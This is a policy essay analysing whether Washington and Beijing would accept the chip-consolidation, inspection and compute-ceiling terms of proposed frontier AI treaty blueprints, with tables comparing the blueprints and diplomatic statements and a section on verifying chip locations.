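# Would major AI powers accept intrusive entry terms in a frontier AI treaty?

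## What do the treaty blueprints ask states to accept?

A frontier AI treaty would be an international agreement in which states limit the development of the most capable AI systems and let one another verify compliance. No such treaty exists, but researchers and campaigners have published several blueprints since 2023, mostly because they fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They think nobody yet knows how to control such a system. The blueprints focus on the United States and China because they lead the field, and if only one halted, that would mostly give the other time to catch up.

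The recurring obligations in the treaty blueprints are that a state bring its AI chips into registered, monitored facilities (chip consolidation), admit foreign or international inspectors to its data centres (on-site inspection), and keep its AI development below an agreed limit (a development ceiling). An entry term is an obligation that a state must accept to become a party. Critics say that neither the United States nor China would accept entry terms like these. The strength of that objection depends partly on details that summaries omit: how low the limit is, who inspects, who can change the rules later, and what a state must do when it joins rather than five years later.

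### Chips, FLOP and H100-equivalents

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a model by running a program that processes enormous amounts of data and adjusts the model's parameters, which can number in the trillions, until the outputs become useful. Post-training is further training after this stage, and inference is running the finished model for users.

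All of this takes more computing power than ordinary computers can supply, so developers connect thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts this year's spending on computing clusters by the biggest American technology companies at some $670 billion, and reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Treaty drafters favour controls on hardware because software is too hard to police. Anyone can copy a program across a border in seconds, but the chips are expensive, come from a handful of factories, and use a conspicuous amount of electricity in large numbers.

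Every blueprint uses two units, the FLOP and the H100-equivalent. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total used in training measures a model's scale. Drafters write these totals as powers of ten, so 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros, a hundred times as much as 10^22. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion FLOP per second at the precision commonly used for AI. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power.

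The strictest current blueprint sets its thresholds at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, a measure of total computation equal to capacity multiplied by time. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would reach the first threshold in about two weeks, the second in about five months and the third in four years.

### The MIRI agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published that blueprint in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to stop progress towards superintelligence until it can be made safe, which could take decades. A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI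 researchers. It sets out the scheme as treaty articles, though the two texts differ in places.

The proposed treaty's first article penalizes states that stay out. Only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, so a state that declines to join is supposed to lose access to them. It is unclear how anyone would enforce this against the United States or China.

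Article IV of the draft requires parties to ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. The draft counts all further training of models that predate the treaty as post-training, so the lower limit stops companies from getting round the ban by improving existing models. Developers need permission for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The state must report the run in advance, hand over the training code, give the staff of a new international agency supervised access to the data, and supply copies of the model on request. The agency can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities. States don't have to report runs below 10^22 FLOP.

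This is a low ceiling. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both came out in 2025, and training either would have been illegal under the treaty. People could keep using existing models, but a signatory would give up the right to train at a scale its companies passed some time ago. The argument for such a low limit is that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that setting the limit too high could be irreversible.

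Article V, on chip consolidation, requires any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Each party has 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find all such clusters and move or register them. The arithmetic above shows why the drafters picked a number like 16, since a hidden cluster of that size would need years to break the main training limit. But it could break the post-training limit in about five months, so the cap on unmonitored chips protects the main training limit much better.

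Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have ongoing physical access to the chips at first, because they think reliable checks on how a chip is being used probably require it. They hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later reduce the number of inspections. Their scheme also includes challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspect site at another party's request, whether or not its owner declared it. The book's draft suggests that a verification team should be able to reach any large cluster from an international airport within 12 hours.

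Better algorithms let a developer get more capability out of the same number of FLOP, so a fixed limit on computation becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that advances frontier AI or would undermine verification, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and other means. This commitment differs in kind from opening a building to inspectors, because a state that signs agrees to police what some of its scientists work on.

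The MIRI agreement puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The book's draft has a 15-seat council, with one vote each for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. The difference matters greatly to the two powers, because neither can be outvoted on a council of two, while a majority of fifteen could approve a challenge inspection in Texas or Guizhou over the host's objection. The draft also lets the agency's director-general change the FLOP limits immediately in an emergency. The change lasts thirty days, after which the council decides, so a state could face different limits from the ones it accepted when it signed.

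Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the United States would give up its lead in AI, states would forgo useful technology, industry would suffer, and verification could leak sensitive information. They also write that the political will for the agreement does not exist today, and they sketch a series of stages leading up to it.

### Plan A

The other leading blueprint aims to slow AI development without stopping it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, published *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario in which a deal between Washington and Beijing delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its recommended course is called Plan A. The scenario has supplements on the details but no articles for a state to sign, so readers have to extract the plan's terms from the narrative.

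In *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), an American president proposes cooperation in 2029 and China accepts. Owners of big data centres and their suppliers, including the chip factories, publicly declare their large purchases and sales. Companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents are covered first, and within a year the declarations extend to every company with more than 0.001 percent of world computing power, about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Each country sends inspectors to the other's infrastructure. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI computing power.

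If 2,800 H100-equivalents is 0.001 percent of the world total in the scenario, that total is around 280 million, and the hidden 1 percent is 2.8 million. Epoch AI estimates that all of China had about 2 million at the end of 2025. Plan A argues that the hidden share would have to compete with the other 99 percent. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team expects to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country training AI on the remainder would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

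In Hamamoto's account of Plan A, chip "consolidation" involves less upheaval than the word suggests, because the two sides fit monitoring devices to each other's existing data centres. Alexander describes something closer to a physical move, with chips going to licensed sites that the other country may audit. Neither version has a single global regulator. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that governments would keep charge of the AI companies at home, and each government could check on the others.

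The ceiling changes over time. During 2029 all new training stops, though inference continues. Development restarts in 2030 under joint rules, and the two countries raise the permitted level of capability at the same rate. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, they hold capability at that level to work on safety, and in 2040 they resume raising it towards superintelligence. An agreed level of capability is harder to define than a number of FLOP. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that the plan explains in great detail how to make computing visible but has no procedures for making decisions.

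Two further terms would be hard for states to accept. The first is that from 2030 developers must make almost all their AI research public. This goes well beyond whole-lab inspection, a separate proposal to give US and Chinese inspectors read access to the internal records of each other's AI companies. The second is that new data centres must be easy to destroy if the deal fails. In the story, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each side would lose the machines if it left the deal.

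The authors do not expect any of this to happen. According to Hamamoto, the five who gave estimates put the chance of Plan A at 3 to 15 percent, and all of them thought a race at nearly full speed was the most likely path, at 25 to 50 percent. Rodriguez and Cox give 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it", and the looser wording may explain the difference. The authors' own analysis, as cited by Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, puts the chance that the deal would fall apart or suffer serious damage in its first decade at roughly 48 percent. If that figure assumes the deal has begun, the chance that Plan A starts and then survives a decade without serious impairment is about 2 to 8 percent.

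I don't think the 3 to 15 percent figure amounts to an admission that the great powers would refuse.

The estimate covers a whole chain of events, starting with an American president who wants the deal and proposes it, so it could be low even if China would accept a deal, because Washington might never offer one. Alexander explains that the scenario assumes good judgment from America but requires every other government to behave realistically. Under those assumptions, the authors find it plausible that China would agree, partly because an enforced tie benefits the side that is behind. Much of their doubt may therefore be about Washington. Hamamoto describes one branch of the scenario in which talks fail because China insists on verifying compliance itself and the United States will not let Chinese inspectors into its data centres.

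### Older blueprints, and what binds when

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed threshold of computation, together with emergency plans, whistleblower protections and a promise to avoid an arms race. The draft left the enforcing agency to later negotiations, so a state could have joined before anyone decided who would inspect it.

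Andrea Miotti later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024. Under the plan, countries would first pass national laws that prevent superintelligence for about 20 years and require licences for large training runs and large computing clusters. They would then set up international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing those laws.

| Blueprint | Chip consolidation | On-site inspection | Development ceiling |
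|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 compute-cap treaty | Not a main provision | Later: states negotiate an enforcement agency | At entry: a cap on computation |
| *A Narrow Path* | First phase: national licences for large clusters | Later: international oversight in the second phase | First phase: national bans on superintelligence |
| MIRI agreement | At entry: all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, within 120 days in the book's draft | At entry: continuing physical access | At entry: no training above 10^24 FLOP, plus research limits |
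| Plan A | First year: public declarations and monitoring devices in data centres | First year: reciprocal inspection | First year: a pause on all new training; from 2030 a rising limit on capability, held in 2035 |

Plan A is the more moderate option over its whole life, as its reputation suggests, but its entry terms are not obviously milder than those of the MIRI agreement. Plan A begins by stopping every new training run in the world, while the MIRI agreement lets developers train below 10^24 FLOP from the start. Plan A promises that the pause will end, but a reluctant government would have to decide how much weight to give that promise before seeing the rules that replace the pause.

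### Would not sign, would not comply, would not stay

"It would never work" can mean at least three things about a treaty like this: states would not sign it, they would sign and then cheat, or they would sign, comply for some years, and then leave. People shift between these claims, but evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The objection that states would not sign is about politics and bargaining, which come before any verification. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts "America would never do it" and "China would never do it" at the top of a list of common objections, separate from the complaint that the plan would fail technically. These two objections are also distinct from each other, because a term that Beijing could accept might lead the US Senate to reject the deal. Friedman argues that giving China access to algorithms and time to catch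 up makes the agreement attractive there and, for the same reason, hard to accept in Washington.

The treaty blueprints deal mostly with cheating. Chip counts, inspectors, satellite images and whistleblowers are all meant to catch a party that hides chips or trains in secret. These measures also affect whether states sign, since a government that expects its rival to cheat has a good reason not to. But even perfect monitoring would not address the concerns of a government that objects to the ceiling itself.

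Monitoring would not keep states in the treaty either. Friedman argues that it can show whether a state has broken a rule but cannot give that state a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson similarly argues that presidents change, popular support for a pause may fade, and the threat to destroy data centres deters exit only while both governments still believe that a fast race would be intolerably dangerous. The 48 percent figure is an estimate about durability, so it does not support the view that Beijing would never sign.

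How much an early exit matters depends on the blueprint. Plan A assumes that the deal may not last and would use the time before it breaks to build AI good enough to help with safety research. The world would then have far more computing power if the deal broke, which is Davidson's worry and the reason for the self-destructing data centres. The MIRI agreement would leave less computing power available, but it might need to hold for decades. If it failed after ten years, safety researchers would have had only older, weaker models to study in the meantime.

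## Would sovereignty and domestic politics stop Washington or Beijing from signing?

Every treaty limits what a state may do, so a sovereignty objection means little unless it names the powers the state would lose. Under the entry terms, people who answer to another government or to an international agency would have a say over privately owned chips and buildings, what scientists may work on, and how fast a country may develop a technology it considers central to its wealth and defence. Some drafts also let outsiders change the terms later. A government can estimate what it would give up under a fixed promise, but under the book's draft of the MIRI agreement it would also have to guess how a director-general might change the FLOP limits in an emergency.

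A government might refuse intrusive entry terms on principle, because it would never let outsiders inspect or limit its AI, whatever it got in return. Or it might refuse them because it thinks the drawbacks currently outweigh the benefits. The two refusals sound the same in public, but better protection for secrets, a larger reward or a frightening accident could reverse only the second. A government that refuses on principle can be expected to reject mild terms as well as severe ones, and to hold the same position from year to year.

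### What the two governments have said and signed

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's 2026 briefing *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached by then.

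Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected global AI governance at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, saying, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over the technology (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Washington argued that countries should keep control of their own AI policies, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. Kratsios repeated the rejection in New Delhi in February 2026 (Daily Tribune, *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

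This looks like a refusal on principle to accept international bodies. The MIRI agreement would create one, with its own inspectors. Plan A relies on reciprocal inspection with no global regulator, so the objection does not obviously apply to it.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit. Washington had issued no matching statement when Asia Society published its briefing.

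In July China set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization through an agreement that 29 countries, including China, signed in Shanghai. *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (Mo, 2026) reports that the organization will have its headquarters in Shanghai, work by consultation under the principles of the UN Charter, and promote AI development that is safe, beneficial and equitable. None of the reported terms would require China to admit inspectors to its data centres, register chips or cap training runs. Beijing can join such a body while giving up little, so its support for global governance is weak evidence that it would accept intrusive entry terms.

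On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

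China had not answered by the next day. By 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments had announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government wrote "AI". The White House had said both sides agreed to use the new name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out a more serious gap, which is that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

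The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Accounts of Trump's speech to Asia-Pacific leaders that day differ in one important word. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, has Trump opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish state news agency, has "globalist" instead. If Trump said "globalist", he was repeating the objection to international bodies, but if he said "robust", he was also objecting to domestic rules, and no government can honour a development ceiling without those. "Globalist" is at least plausible, because Trump also talked that day of protecting national sovereignty from "rogue globalist organizations", citing the International Criminal Court as the example,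 according to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

It is also unclear what Trump and Xi agreed about guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Trump claims only that both leaders thought guardrails were good. A day later, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026), Trump said he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures, which suggests the measures do not exist yet.

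The understanding on military AI is a little more specific. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that both leaders wanted a human involved before any major military operation. This goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it restricts only how armies use AI, leaving both countries free to build whatever they like. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work.

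| Date | Statement or agreement | Main content | Inspection, chip or ceiling duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2025, Feb 2026 | US statements at the UN and in New Delhi | Rejection of centralised international control | None |
| May 2026 | Beijing summit | An AI dialogue, announced by China | None |
| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperation and consultation among 29 signatories | None reported |
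| 20 Sept 2026 | US incident-alert proposal | Notice of serious AI incidents | None; export controls excluded |
| 26 Sept 2026 | Washington summit | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | None |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Trump's speech in Shenzhen | Opposition to "robust" or "globalist" regulation | None |
| 19 Nov 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" | Unspecified safety measures | None reported |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Human-control understanding | A human involved in major military operations | None; it limits use only |

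The two countries have moved further apart on chips, which every blueprint would put under joint monitoring. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

The record contains no case of either government accepting an entry term or refusing reciprocal inspection. Both have agreed to measures that require them to give up almost nothing. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University gives the obvious explanation in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She says both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but both also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

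### What an American president can promise

Trump could make all of these agreements on presidential authority alone, but the entry terms would require the cooperation of others. Friedman points out that AI laboratories and data centres are privately owned, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts hear property and constitutional claims, individual states influence energy and construction, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. So even a president who badly wanted the deal could fail to deliver it.

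The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty. If all 100 vote, 34 opponents can block it. A president can instead ask Congress to approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as Richard Nixon did with the 1972 interim agreement on nuclear missiles. That takes a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate. The quickest route is for the president to sign an executive agreement without Congress, but the next president can drop it.

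Republicans lost control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, but Democrats may also be hard to win over to a deal with Beijing. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, called Trump's summit with Xi and Vladimir Putin "a historic embarrassment" and accused the president of bowing to adversaries. Schumer was criticising a meeting that produced little, and he might view a treaty with real verification more favourably. Still, senators who opposed such a treaty would have an easy argument against it, because it could allow Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

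The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful guide to what happens after signing, because it sends international inspectors into private industrial plants. The United States signed it in January 1993. The Senate consented in April 1997, by 74 votes to 26, and Congress took another 18 months to pass the law that let inspectors into private facilities. The MIRI agreement's 120-day deadline for consolidating chips would run from the treaty's entry into force, so the wait for Senate consent would not count against it. But if the implementing law took as long as it did for chemical weapons, the United States would miss the deadline by more than a year.

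American search law would slow inspectors down without keeping them out. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, so when the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required the government to get a warrant if an owner refuses entry. A routine inspection needs an administrative warrant, and a challenge inspection needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. Under an AI treaty, an American judge might have to decide whether Chinese satellite images of a warehouse amount to probable cause while a team that is supposed to arrive within 12 hours waits at the airport. Congress also allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If Washington asked for the same exception for AI, Beijing would surely want it too.

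Property law mostly affects the cost of a treaty. The Fifth Amendment requires fair compensation when the government takes private property, and companies would argue that this includes moving their chips or permanently installing monitoring devices in their buildings. Courts are less likely to require compensation when a rule only restricts how owners use their property, so a training limit might cost taxpayers less than chip consolidation. Compensation equal to 1 percent of this year's $670 billion spending on computing clusters would be $6.7 billion. Congress would have to appropriate it, along with the money for inspectors and equipment.

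The research terms might be harder to defend in court than the inspections. The MIRI agreement would prohibit some AI research, and American courts treat much scientific publication as protected speech. Plan A could also face a challenge, because it would require developers to publish almost everything and courts treat trade secrets as property.

Friedman writes that "an election mandate is not an administrative apparatus", which is right about a decade-long inspection regime. But an American government can move fast where it already has the legal power. In June 2026, according to Asia Society's briefing, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, without a vote in Congress. That law would not authorize Chinese inspections in Texas. But its use in June suggests that a frightened administration could restrict American companies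 well before the Senate approved a treaty, so the legal obstacles are more serious for inspection than for a temporary limit on the most advanced models.

American promises are worth less to Beijing because the next administration may not keep them. The Geneva channel did not continue after Trump succeeded Biden. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the channel being run by generalist diplomats and White House staff, with no agency that had both the technical skill and the authority to carry it on. Presidents have also withdrawn from formal treaties without a vote in Congress, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump did with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. If the next president left an AI treaty, China could not take back the detailed information that foreign inspectors had already gathered about its computing.

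### What Beijing can promise

China has no equivalent of the US Senate. If Xi wanted a treaty, the legislature would ratify it. The domestic obstacles are how officials would carry it out and what the Communist Party wants AI for.

*A Narrow Path* relies heavily on national regulators with enough independence from politics to shut down training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies. Chinese regulators have strong powers, but they use them when the Party wants them to. In 2020 they stopped the share listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute, after its founder Jack Ma had publicly criticised Chinese financial regulation. Zhuang Rongwen, head of the agency that clears generative AI services for release, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. A regulator in that position could stop any AI company in China if the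 leadership asked, but not a project the leadership wanted to continue.

Local government creates a different problem, because the leadership in Beijing might want to comply and still fail. Chinese officials build careers on growth, investment and prestige, so they have reasons to shield a successful local company from the rules. During the national clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong provinces protected their industries by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. This changed when the central government sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed local officials. An AI treaty could meet the same resistance in Anhui, home of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, or in Guizhou, which has attracted many of the country's cloud computing centres.

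Companies could also evade the rules without help from officials. A laboratory might split a large training run into pieces that each fall below the FLOP limit, run some of them on smuggled chips, and combine the results later. Its internal safety committee would certify each piece. Laboratories elsewhere could do this too, but Chinese technology firms have thin margins and weak internal oversight, and some have broken rules for much smaller gains.

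Most of this is evidence that China would have trouble complying, not that it would refuse to sign. Expecting loose enforcement at home could even make signing easier for Beijing, since it would be giving up less. But it would be harder for Washington to sign, because American senators would ask why they should accept limits that Chinese provinces will evade.

China's civil nuclear industry is a counterexample to the more pessimistic versions of this argument. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities in China alongside Chinese regulators, who sit inside Party-led ministries and have no political independence. By most accounts the system works. It does not need an independent Chinese regulator because it depends on technical competence and on outsiders taking their own measurements. The IAEA also offers equipment and training, which lets foreign experts watch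 local operators without accusing anyone of cheating.

China's acceptance of nuclear inspections is a limited precedent. As one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, China accepts these inspections voluntarily and chooses which civil facilities to list. The MIRI agreement and Plan A would cover nearly all large-scale computing, including some that the military uses. The precedent shows that China doesn't reject foreign inspectors on principle, but it doesn't show that China would open sites it would prefer to keep closed.

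Treaty designers face a trade-off between respecting sovereignty and avoiding reliance on national institutions. *A Narrow Path* respects sovereignty more than the other blueprints because it leaves enforcement to national regulators at first, so it also depends most on Chinese institutions that are weak or politically controlled. The MIRI agreement sends in international inspectors from the start. It therefore relies much less on the honesty of Chinese officials, but a government that dislikes outside control would find it much more offensive.

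Self-reliance may be the most serious obstacle in Beijing. Friedman argues that the Party regards technological independence as essential to economic growth, military modernisation and its own security. Plan A predicts that Chinese leaders will change position once they understand what superintelligence could do. Friedman replies that they might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI from an international project that exposed their research and limited the Party's power.

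The chip market fits this reading. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy with a licence, because it is building its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. He has an interest in making American controls look successful. But if China is willing to forgo better foreign chips to reduce its dependence on America, an offer of chips will secure less cooperation than it once would have. The offer will also lose value as Chinese chips improve, which gives Beijing less reason to sign or, if it has already signed, to stay.

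### Does Plan A give each country the other's strengths?

Friedman criticises Plan A for having the United States suddenly command its industry the way China does, and China become as open to auditors as the United States. China can finance infrastructure, direct companies, allocate land and electricity, and mobilise industry, but it is bad at independent auditing, at truthfully disclosing activity linked to the military, and at accepting outside limits on the Party's discretion. The United States has stronger courts, deep private expertise and useful allies, but it struggles to direct companies and physical infrastructure quickly.

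The American half of this criticism is stronger. Under Plan A, Washington would have to impose the first-year terms on a privately owned industry, and the history of the chemical weapons treaty suggests that inspections alone would take longer than a year. The Chinese half goes a bit too far. Under reciprocal inspection, American inspectors would do the checking, so China would not have to audit itself honestly. Friedman is still right that inspectors need a starting point. Both sides would have to rely to some extent on each other's initial declarations of computing power, and on shared rules for what counts as evidence and who settles disputes.

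In both governments, according to Asia Society's briefing, the people who understand frontier models are not the people with authority. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has no regulatory power and depends on voluntary agreements with AI companies. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its leader, Collin Burns, four days after he started. The nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutions that does not test models itself, although several of its members do. China's foreign and commerce ministries can attend talks but cannot give orders to the military, the security services or the economic planners.

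For now, it is unclear which office in either capital could judge whether a proposed FLOP limit was a good bargain. Governments can fix this faster than they can change a constitution, and Asia Society suggests that the dialogue itself might push both to do so. Over the next year or two, Asia Society expects a layered set of technical exchanges and confidence-building measures, but no arms-control treaty.

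### How much do the refusals prove?

Defenders of the blueprints point out that states have given up this kind of sovereignty before. As members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, China and the United States have already agreed to let international inspectors into private plants, and even to accept challenge inspections. Cold War rivals went further and admitted each other's inspectors to military sites. These precedents make it hard to argue that either government rejects foreign inspection in principle.

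A critic can reasonably argue that AI is different, because the great powers gave up little they still wanted when they renounced chemical weapons, whereas both want frontier AI very much. But that is an objection to how much they would have to give up, not to the loss of sovereignty itself. Most of the sovereignty objection similarly consists of practical worries that the inspectors might steal secrets, the ceiling might freeze one side in second place, or the other side might cheat. A treaty could address each of these at least partly. The remaining objection of principle is the American refusal to let an international body control AI, which Washington has repeated often enough that a treaty drafter should believe it. The MIRI agreement would therefore have to give the United States a veto over its agency, as the two-member council seems to do, and drop the director-general's emergency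 powers.

The other common reply is that governments exaggerate their reluctance before a negotiation, so early refusals are a poor guide to what they will eventually accept. The record partly supports this. China had not responded to the incident-alert proposal on 21 September, but by the 26th it had agreed to an incident channel. Kratsios rejected global governance in February, and seven months later the same administration offered to tell Beijing about its AI accidents. But both changes involved terms that required little of either government. They show that official positions can change, but they are very weak evidence that either government would accept foreign inspectors.

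Friendly statements should be discounted in the same way. Xi said in Washington that AI must always remain under human control, and Beijing regularly endorses international cooperation on safety. None of this has required China to give anything up, so it should not reassure anyone about inspections. Actions that involve some sacrifice are better evidence, and they are discouraging. America keeps tightening its chip controls, and China keeps building an industry that can do without American chips. But both would probably act this way while no deal was on offer, even if they would accept a good one.

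A refusal over terms can also last a very long time. Trump has wanted a nuclear arms reduction treaty with both Russia and China since his first term, and China has consistently rejected the talks. Its stated reason is that it has far fewer warheads, a little over 600, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. This objection is about relative position, so it would presumably weaken if the numbers were closer. The three leaders left Shenzhen in November with a promise of dialogue on nuclear risks but no timetable. Winning agreement by changing an AI treaty's terms might likewise take longer than the blueprints allow.

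The critics do think some measures are possible. Friedman would welcome notifications between the two countries, conditional relief from export controls, and managed access to declared civilian clusters, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, and domestic laws that could survive a change of leader. Much of the disagreement with the blueprints is therefore about sequence. The MIRI agreement and Plan A put nearly everything into the first year in case superintelligence arrives before a gradual process achieves enough. Domestic politics strongly favours the gradual process in both countries, especially the United States.

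## Could governments find their AI chips and bring them under monitoring?

The MIRI agreement and Plan A both start with finding the chips, because inspectors can only monitor the ones they know about. Most chips would stay where they are under the MIRI agreement and in Hamamoto's account of Plan A. The harder tasks are finding small clusters and convincing a rival that no large ones have been left out.

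### From declaration to monitoring

First, anyone with a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents is legally required to declare it to their own government, which then gives the international agency a register of locations, chip types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. The government updates the register every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before any chips move, and the agency must approve the move. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, since a company could otherwise write off good chips and use them elsewhere.

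Officials then compare the declarations with sales records. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. If the records show 4,000 chips going to a company that declared 3,000, someone has to explain the other 1,000. Foreign inspectors might check only samples.

Other methods are meant to find chips missing from the records. An H100 draws 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs power lines that satellites can see. Inspectors would visit any site with suspiciously large electricity demand, including aluminium smelters, in case someone has converted one into a data centre. Governments would also interview technicians, protect whistleblowers, run sting operations against smugglers and offer to buy chips from owners who come forward.

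Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can stay in place under private ownership if inspectors can secure them and install monitoring equipment. Clusters below 1,000 move to a monitored facility, and their owners use them remotely. Scher and colleagues think this is the only feasible approach short of destroying the chips, because today's chips are not secure enough for remote monitoring.

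The timetable starts with the largest sites. Monitoring begins on day 1 at sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 at those with more than 1,000, and by day 100 at those with more than 100. Clusters of 16 to 100 take until the second year. But the treaty text allows only 120 days for everything above 16, so an honest government could be in breach on day 121. The drafters could fix this by staging the legal deadlines too, although they worry that this would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

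### Why the line is at 16 chips

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. Sixteen H100s would then perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second and take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins. The main training limit of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times higher and would take them about five years. A thousand chips would reach that limit in about 29 days.

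The table repeats this calculation for other sizes. It also gives Scher and colleagues' timetable and their view of how hard each size is to find.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Monitored by | Difficulty of finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
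| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | Day 100 | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Year 2 | Challenging |

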